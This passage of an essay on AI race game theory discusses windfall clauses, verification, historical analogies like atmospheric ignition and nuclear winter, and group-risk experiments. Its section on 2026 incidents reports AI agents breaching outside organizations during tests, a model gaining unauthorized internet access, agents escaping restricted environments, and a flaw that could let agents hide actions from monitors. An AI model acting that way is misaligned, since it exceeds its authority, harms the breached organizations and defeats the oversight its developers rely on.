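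The proposed donations were also much smaller than half. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper with the same title, outlined a scale like that of an income tax. A company would give 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of any above that. A company earning $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, less than a tenth of its profits. In the example, donating that share would raise the threshold to 1.39.

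The 2020 report argues that this weak effect is a merit because the clause should do little to discourage innovation, but Tan needs the clause to discourage early deployment. The report also acknowledges that the clause shares profits without sharing control, and that investors might prefer companies that haven't signed.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reaches a more hopeful result by adding a windfall clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses how careful to be. A company that pledges to give away most of the prize has less reason to take risks to win it. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives up an advantage by signing first.

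Their formulas imply that companies are more willing to sign a clause when the race is more dangerous. If two companies (with μ = 2) each consider losing to the other half as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 per cent. Both then gain by pledging the whole prize if they consider giving it away at most 42 per cent as bad as a disaster. If they consider losing just as bad as a disaster, the risk without a clause is 42 per cent, and both gain from the pledge if they consider giving the prize away at most 71 per cent as bad as a disaster.

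A company that already knows it is ahead may still want a clause pledging part of the prize. Suppose it would otherwise have to run a 50 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead, and considers giving the prize away 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. If it pledges 62.5 per cent of the prize, it can remove the risk entirely, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave the clause during the race. But a company that has already won would gain by keeping the money, and could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The 2020 report suggests giving the body that distributes the donations a stake in the company, and access to any AI that might help the company in court. Neither measure would help much against a winner that could ignore courts.

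### Sharing technology instead of money

A leader could also promise to pay a rival to stay out of the race, but the leader may break that promise before anyone wins. As the leader pulls further ahead, the rival becomes less able to resume the race, so the leader has less reason to keep paying. A rival that foresees this won't accept the deal.

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes sharing technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. In the paper's model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The laggard can still resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, so the leader has a lasting reason to honor it. The model doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

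When the rewards of winning are high, the agreement works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little need to bargain.

In Tan's model, an agreement of this kind would make the leader compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys. This would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, still short of the planner's 11.25. The laggard also has to accept that the leader may eventually win, so the arrangement suits a state that fears a catastrophe more than coming second. Something suitable to share may be hard to find, since discoveries that improve ordinary AI may also help a laggard build the forbidden kind.

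### Verification and the late sprint

Tan's other remedy is verification, including monitoring of computing hardware and independent safety audits. He expects it to calm a race early on, when neither side can deploy soon. It could also correct mistaken fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a side that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. The penalty also requires verification, since nobody can charge a developer for an uncertified deployment that goes unnoticed.

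Tan expects the opposite effect near the end of the race. A laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. With monitoring, the race would then stay calm for a long time and speed up sharply at the end.

Tan doesn't work out when the sprint would happen, but his payoffs for systems that differ in safety make this possible. Suppose the leader's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and the laggard's has a 0.5 chance, with V = 4 and D = 20. If C is the further loss from coming second to a safe system, the laggard's advantage from deploying first is

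0.5V − I − (0.9 − 0.5)D + 0.9C = 0.9C − 7.

The laggard would sprint only if C were above 7.8, or above 88 with D at 200. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter the late sprint, because the laggard would be replacing a safer system with a more dangerous one. A laggard that didn't much fear defeat would let the leader win. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that a side may give up the prize when it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk.

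This depends on the laggard knowing that its system is the less safe one. If it thinks the two are equally safe, D cancels out again and the laggard again has reason to sprint. Monitoring that reveals only how close a rival is to deploying could therefore be more dangerous than monitoring that also reveals the rival's safety test results.

Tan wants to combine verification with prize-sharing to prevent the sprint. In the D = 20 example, a promised share of 0.44 would raise the level of C at which the laggard sprints from 7.8 to 10.5. That helps, but it would not restrain a government that considers defeat as bad as the catastrophe. Such a government might attack the project instead of deploying its own system, and verification could supply the evidence of rapid self-improvement that Rendall and colleagues think might provoke an attack.

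### Would anyone agree to the rules?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes stopping the race well before a sprint becomes possible. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to current AI applications. Neither side would then need to divide a prize that nobody could yet win, but both would have to accept checks on their work for as long as the danger lasted.

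The size of the catastrophe matters more when players choose rules than when they race. At the preemption threshold, each player expects a payoff of −4 if D is 20 and −40 if D is 200. A rule that reliably stopped both from deploying would give each player 0, so it would be worth ten times as much in the second case. Tan allows for this. He thinks limited disasters could slow the race if they led governments to introduce penalties or prize-sharing.

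*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It predicts that governments with a similar fear of AI would worry less about sovereignty. Its analysis assumes that governments see the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s.

Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to persuade the leading state to sign an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a state's incentives to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and its closest rival. A leader that expects to win safely gives up more by signing than a laggard does, and may prefer to wait. If its lead shrinks, it will have more reason to sign, but both sides may also be closer to being able to deploy.

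## Have shared catastrophes restrained rivals before?

Nobody has yet reached AGI, so evidence on whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals has to come from other situations. During the Second World War, physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the Cold War, climate scientists warned that a large nuclear attack could cause famine in the attacking country. More recently, researchers have paid students to play games in which everyone in a group can lose their money at once.

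### Could an atomic bomb burn the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already thinking about a stronger weapon that would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the nearby air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the planet and kill everyone.

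*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer then took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed experiments to rule out a chain reaction. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, estimated that the chance of one was very low.

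*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), a secret 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, contains the fullest early calculation. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays when other particles deflect them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

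The report exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. It assumed that colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than was likely, and that each fusion would release the most energy possible. Even so, energy losses were at least 1.6 times the gains at every temperature. The ratio was that low only at temperatures thousands of times higher than a bomb could produce in the air. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to such temperatures to keep the reaction going.

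Konopinski and his co-authors still called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this in the early 1950s, and that fusion proved less likely than Konopinski and his co-authors had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists who took the measurements why the results mattered.

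### What did the physicists believe when they tested the bomb?

The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, a year before the report. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science writer John Horgan printed a 1991 interview in which Bethe called the idea that the bomb might ignite the air "absolute nonsense". Bethe said he had been completely certain it would not, and had worried only that the bomb might not go off. Enrico Fermi took bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension.

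Bethe had been more guarded soon after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a comment in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the question and played down the effort and concern involved. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller had another group redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

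Compton remembered being far more alarmed. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), an opinion piece, quotes his 1956 memoir, where he recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He also recalled deciding that nobody should make the bombs unless scientists had firmly and reliably concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea.

In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million, according to Nautilus. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere.

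The figure of three in a million is also doubtful because the 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost, which shows how far the air is from burning but doesn't give a probability. Somebody would have had to judge how likely the physics was to be wrong to produce such a figure. There is better evidence that Compton was willing to give up the bomb, since this appears in his own memoir, although he wrote it more than a decade after the event.

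### Would giving up the bomb have kept the air safe?

Taken at face value, three in a million is an extraordinarily strict limit. In the running example, with a prize of 4 and a cost of 1, a developer without a rival would set that limit only if D were about a million. (This figure and the others computed below from the running example are again only illustrations.)

But Compton believed he had a rival. His comparison between Nazi rule and the end of the world assumed that the Americans could prevent the catastrophe by giving up the bomb. If Germany then built one, the air over Germany would burn just as easily as the air over New Mexico. Tan has to assume that both players' systems are equally dangerous, but here the laws of physics guaranteed it. An American who was certain that Germany would explode a bomb would therefore have had no reason to hold back, even if D were a million.

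The best choice for the Americans could have been different if Germany might have held back too. A footnote in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a high enough chance of ignition would have made the race for the bomb a stag hunt. Suppose the true risk had been ten times Compton's supposed limit. By the earlier formula for a player unsure of its rival, the Americans would have done better to stop if they thought Germany even 6 per cent likely to hold back.

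They had some reason to think so, because German physicists could do the same calculation. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth he ruled might become a glowing star. Germany gave up on building a bomb during the war mainly because it would have taken too long. Still, the rival Compton feared was not racing hard and had some concern about the danger.

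The Americans acted less dramatically than Compton's later words suggest. According to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer decided that the fear of a German bomb left them no choice but to continue while they worked out the risk. They could do both because only exploding a bomb could ignite the air. By the time of the test, most of the physicists were satisfied that it was safe. Germany had also surrendered two months earlier, so the Americans were no longer racing Hitler.

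The episode therefore never tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe could stop a race. As in the AI race, the prize was great, since being the only country with the bomb was a great advantage, and the danger would have struck everyone. But a few physicists could use known physics to largely settle whether the danger was real, three years before anyone had to act. No comparable calculation exists for AGI, and the 20 per cent risk that Tan takes from industry leaders is more than 60,000 times the limit that Buck reported.

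### Would a nuclear attacker destroy itself?

Scientists still take the other nuclear catastrophe seriously. When cities burn, black smoke can rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the problem of smoke from nuclear fires in the early 1980s. Toon, Turco and others extended that work and found that the smoke would cool the whole planet, an effect known as nuclear winter (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*).

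Robock and Toon (2012) argued in *Self-assured destruction* that a nuclear attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because a war between them could still produce a nuclear winter after the cuts planned under the New START treaty.

Robock and Toon considered a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. Although those bombs would have about 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, Robock and Toon expected temperatures to fall below those of the Little Ice Age. Farm output in parts of the United States and China would drop by about 20 per cent for four years and by 10 per cent for a decade. Toon and colleagues had earlier estimated that such a war would directly cause about 44 million casualties and produce about 6.6 million tonnes of smoke.

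Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

Some researchers doubt that the smoke would rise so high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated both the fires and the climate for a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little lasting effect on the world's climate. Robock's group objected that the simulated fires had too little fuel. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers can't burn a modern city to test the models. It matters less for a full-scale war, which would produce far more smoke.

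### Why does the winter not cancel?

The earlier formula for a first strike assumed that a successful attack cost the attacker only I. Nuclear winter adds a loss, N, that comes whether or not the strike disarms the rival. If w is the chance that the smoke causes such a winter, the expected payoff of striking is

pV − (1 − p)D − I − wN.

If both sides stay at peace, a would-be attacker gets 0, so the expected cost of a nuclear winter, wN, counts in full against attacking. With a 95 per cent chance of disarming the rival, a prize of 4 and D = 20, an attacker that ignored the climate would expect to gain 1.8. If a winter would cost it another 20, a 10 per cent chance of one would be enough to turn that gain into an expected loss. Such an attacker could therefore ignore the risk of winter only if the scientific dispute were settled almost entirely in the critics' favour.

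Nuclear winter can deter even an attacker that is certain to disarm its rival. When p = 1, the attacker faces no retaliation, and a prize of 4 leaves it a gain of 3. An expected climate loss above 3 outweighs that gain.

Now suppose the attacker is certain that its rival is about to launch an attack large enough to cause the same winter. It will lose N whether it strikes or waits, so N cancels exactly as D does in Tan's model. In between, let q again be the chance that the rival will attack. If winter is certain after any attack (w = 1), the advantage of striking over waiting is

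pV − I + (q − (1 − p))D − (1 − q)N.

Nuclear winter counts against striking in proportion to 1 − q, the chance that waiting would keep the peace. A worse winter is therefore a reason to wait unless war is certain, but worse retaliation becomes a reason to strike once the rival seems likely enough to attack.

In a crisis, the prospect of nuclear winter discourages a first strike much more than the prospect of worse retaliation does. At p = 0.8 and D = 20, a winter with a loss of 20 raises Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of being attacked that would justify striking first, from 9 per cent to 55 per cent. A winter with a loss of 200 raises it to 92 per cent. Making retaliation ten times worse raised it only to about 19 per cent. A government that believed in nuclear winter could therefore wait through much more frightening warnings without striking first.

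This assumes that an attacker can't avoid causing a nuclear winter. Since most of the smoke would come from burning cities, an attacker might hope to avoid one by aiming at remote missile silos. It would still have to worry about retaliation, which might burn cities and cause one anyway.

### Did planners change course?

Robock and Toon complained in 2012 that military planners still treated the environmental effects of nuclear war as collateral damage, and that treaties considered only how many weapons a country needed to destroy its opponent's forces. They wanted arsenals cut until a war could no longer threaten most of humanity. If governments had fully accepted that a large strike was suicidal, they would have had little use for forces big enough to carry one out.

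Robock has since argued that the theory of nuclear winter helped to end the nuclear arms race. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s, a few years after the first studies, and then shrank by more than four-fifths. But the failing Soviet economy and improving relations with the United States would have been enough to bring large cuts. Gorbachev's testimony suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe can make leaders more willing to negotiate, but it doesn't show that the fear ever stopped an attack.

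It is hard to tell from history whether fear of nuclear winter restrained either power, because both also expected retaliation. An attacker that already expects to lose 18.6 from striking is deterred with or without a winter. The effect of winter alone could be seen only in a government that believed it could disarm its rival, and no government since the 1950s is known to have been confident of that.

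Nuclear winter is closer to the mutual restraint of the stag hunt than to Tan's race. The two sides start at peace, which lasts unless someone breaks it, and neither assumes the other will attack. A state also gains no decisive prize by being the first to cause a nuclear winter. The case supports the view that a shared catastrophe can deter rivals when restraint would prevent it, but it offers little evidence about players who think a rival will act anyway.

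### Groups that can lose everything together

Experimenters can control what players expect and how much they stand to lose, although the stakes are small. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all six faced a fixed chance of losing the rest of their money.

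A fair share of the target was €20. The second and third columns of the table follow from the rules, and the last column shows the results for ten groups in each version.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | What a player keeps if all pay a fair share | What a player expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
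| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The danger did affect behaviour, since groups succeeded much more often when failure was more costly. But in the 90 per cent version, half the groups still failed, even though cooperating was worth five times as much as doing nothing. That version is a stag hunt, because paying is a player's best choice if everyone else pays their share, but a player whose partners pay nothing can't save the group alone.

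Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how uncertainty changes such a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, and every chip returned 5 cents to each member. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could announce how much they planned to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

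When players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the loss. They did about as well when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15 on average, even if the exact size of the loss is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the chip returns another 5 cents, so the buyer loses 80 cents even though the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that a known threshold makes the game a coordination problem, while an uncertain one turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

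This experiment doesn't support Tan's claim that the size of a catastrophe doesn't matter, because it tested uncertainty about the loss, not a larger loss. The average loss was €15 whether or not the players knew its exact size. With the threshold between 100 and 200, a loss of more than €95 would have given players a selfish reason to buy even a €1 chip. A bad enough catastrophe can restore the incentive to cooperate, as it does in Polborn's model, where nobody knows how loose a system can be before it causes a disaster.

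In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how precisely the players knew the threshold. Cooperation often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, and the change between the two was abrupt. With the payoffs above, an extra €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Slightly better knowledge would therefore make no difference to a group whose range is much wider than that.

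That is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developer loses control of it. A company that is told the limit lies within the next few generations of models can reasonably think that one more step adds little risk. Research that locates this limit more precisely might encourage more restraint than research showing that the danger is worse than people thought.

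Even so, cooperation is easier in these games than in a race with a decisive prize. Free riders keep their money but don't gain power over anyone else. Other members can also make up for a free rider by giving more, while a single developer can cause an AI catastrophe however careful the others are. The players are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can watch each other and adjust, than like Tan's.

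### Races to move first

Other experiments include the prize but not the shared disaster. In *Preemption Games* (2010), Steven Anderson, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea let people invest in an opportunity whose value rose and fell at random. The first to invest took the whole payoff. Competition sharply lowered the value at which people invested. It also made them pay much less attention to how the value was likely to move, which a lone investor has good reason to consider. The experiment found the erosion of the waiting margin that Weeds described in real people under time pressure.

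*Preemptive Strike* (2013), by Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi, tests a situation closer to Schelling's householder and burglar. Two players each had a button that took a little money from whoever pressed it, took much more from the other player and prevented the other from striking back. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money, so neither had anything to gain from an attack except safety. Players attacked much more often when the other player also had a button than when only they did, which shows that fear alone was enough to make some of them strike.

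A player in that game could save herself by pressing first, which Tan's players can't do. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat a loss that hits them whether or not they press first. The 2026 experiment on an idealised AI race can't show this either, because its participants bore only their own risk.

A simple, direct test would have pairs of players race to launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of failing. The first to launch would get a prize of 4, and if the system failed, both players would lose 8 in some pairs and 20 in others. By Tan's argument, the size of the loss won't matter if a player knows that the opponent is a program that will certainly launch. If the opponent is a person who may hold back, the larger loss turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and players should launch less often. If they launched just as often, people would be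 treating a rival's launch as certain even when it wasn't, and Tan's default would describe the race better than the payoffs alone can justify.

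## Did the AI incidents of 2026 slow the race?

Tan expects limited AI disasters to do little by themselves to slow the race, a prediction that real events can already test. Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that would frighten everyone into putting safety first. Tan gives three examples of such disasters: a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a control system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and people outside government who use freely available AI models to make a new pathogen.

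His reason is that D cancels out, so a higher estimate of it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. An accident would slow the race only if it were bad enough to make governments impose penalties or make the winner share the prize. Because of the saviour premium, an accident could even speed the race up. He thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. He cites Growiec and Prettner, who argued in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that people who recognize a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it.

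An accident can change more than the players' estimate of D, though. In the running example with D = 20, suppose it lowers everyone's estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.6. A player that is sure its rival will deploy still gains 1.4 by leading. But a player that is unsure now has to think its rival only 10 per cent likely to hold back before doing so itself, compared with 38 per cent before. (These figures, and the others computed from the example below, are again only illustrations.)

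The effect also depends on which company had the accident. Suppose a company's accident lowers the estimate of its own system's safety to 0.7, while its rival's stays at 0.8. The company would then gain 0.2 by following instead of leading, but its rival's gain from leading would rise from 2.2 to 4.2. If both companies have accidents and both estimates fall to 0.7, each gains 1.8 by leading, and D again makes no difference.

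### The breaches and the first pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both incidents were far less severe than the disasters on Tan's list, so they can't show how companies would react to one.

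Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI said that testing more capable models was becoming riskier, even inside the company, and that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risk.

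OpenAI paused its large training run because of both the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Three days later Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

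On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access against the company's rules. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

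### What were the companies afraid of?

A developer whose agents break into someone else's computers has reasons to stop even if it gives no thought to human extinction. The victims may sue, regulators may investigate and customers may leave. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These consequences fall on the developer alone, like the penalty in Tan's remedy, so they can restrain even a company that ignores the shared catastrophe.

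The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is even easier to explain. An agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product, and few businesses would want to give it access to their systems.

A company can delay its own product out of self-interest without supporting an industry-wide slowdown. On 15 September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

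OpenAI's staff may well have feared a catastrophe too, but these pauses still would not contradict Tan. A model that escapes during training adds danger whatever rivals do, as a second deployment did in the earlier example. The company can remove that danger by repairing its test environment, and if it does so quickly, it doesn't have to give up the prize. D cancels only when stopping means letting a rival lead.

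Evidence against the cancellation would have to be a company stopping out of fear of the catastrophe, with no embarrassing incident of its own to deal with, even though it expected its rivals to carry on and perhaps overtake it.

### Promises to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs, after years of feuding, had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

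Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. This would provide a way to slow down later, which is a more modest request than an immediate pause.

The executives' replies are the best evidence against Tan's prediction that an accident would speed up the race. OpenAI's troubles gave its rivals an opportunity to argue that they were the safe ones and should therefore win the race, but in public, at least, they said the opposite.

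But their words prove little about what they will do. In the running example, a player that deploys gets −1.8 if its rival holds back and −2.9 if its rival also tries to deploy. So a company that intended to race would still want its competitors to believe in restraint. Outside evaluators are more informative because they could tell other companies whether a developer was keeping its promise.

Even sincere promises might not be enough in a race with several players. Suppose one of the four labs thinks each of the other three is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is 51 per cent, which is above the 38 per cent that a player needs at D = 20, though that threshold comes from a two-player game and is only a rough guide here. If the lab also counts a Chinese developer that it thinks is as likely to race as not, the chance that everyone holds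 back falls to 26 per cent, so the labs could trust each other a good deal and still race because of a developer outside their group.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. They also reported that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay could be a real sacrifice, although a company whose agents had recently attacked another firm might have struggled to attract investors anyway. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, also saw a rare agreement between the labs, but found that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

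New models kept appearing during these weeks. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its pause, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI had stopped its own training two days before that launch. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

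A company can pace itself and still release new models, so the releases don't prove hypocrisy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace keep improving their systems at the speed of safety research. An AI model that a company launches in September also reflects decisions it made months earlier. The releases do show that none of the companies stopped competing for customers. Only the next round of training would show whether they had changed course.

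### Did training resume?

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several, which the company then closed.

The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, so its rivals may have thought for three weeks that it was still paused. A lag that short would hardly matter in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but it shows how little competitors can see of each other's training. The day before the announcement, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions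 from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

Anthropic's next delay is harder to reconcile with Tan's model. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it built the next generation, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). By then, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had been training again for two months.

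So Anthropic gave up some time to a competitor that had not stopped, apparently out of concern about what its own next model might do. That is close to the behaviour that the cancellation rules out. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Growiec and Prettner argue that fear makes people invest less in preventing disaster, but it did not have that effect here.

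Still, Anthropic had other reasons to accept a delay. Some of the new safeguards make its models harder to steal, which protects its lead. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the lost time. The company had also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, so it could afford a delay more easily than a month earlier.

A reputation for caution is also valuable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If caution attracts staff and customers, a company has a reason to practise some of it even if it doesn't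 fear the catastrophe.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, so its example encourages others to do both. He notes that Amodei accepts a company can set a good example from second place. This weakens the argument for being at the front, because a company that can improve its rivals' standards from behind has less need to beat them.

The delays were also very short compared with the gap between private and competitive incentives in Tan's model. The table uses his formula for safety research, with λ = 0.5 per year and an initial catastrophe risk of 20 per cent.

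| Extra time for safety research | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 19.7% |
| Two weeks (OpenAI, August) | 19.6% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 18.9% |
| A little over eleven months | 12.5% |

The last row shows how long a developer without a rival would wait in the running example, with a prize of 4 and D = 20. Nobody knows the real value of λ, and extra staff could get more safety research done in each week of a pause. But even if Anthropic's transfers doubled the speed of safety research for those six weeks, the risk would fall only to 17.8 per cent. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. A long extension, while OpenAI carried on, would be much stronger evidence against Tan than anything that happened in 2026.

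### What the companies asked for

In his second essay, Amodei argued that voluntary measures would not be enough and proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent assessors would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

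In Tan's terms, this is an attempt to change the payoffs, because a blocked release hurts only the company that built the dangerous model. Amodei's appeal for a law also suggests that he doesn't expect his company's restraint alone to hold back the others.

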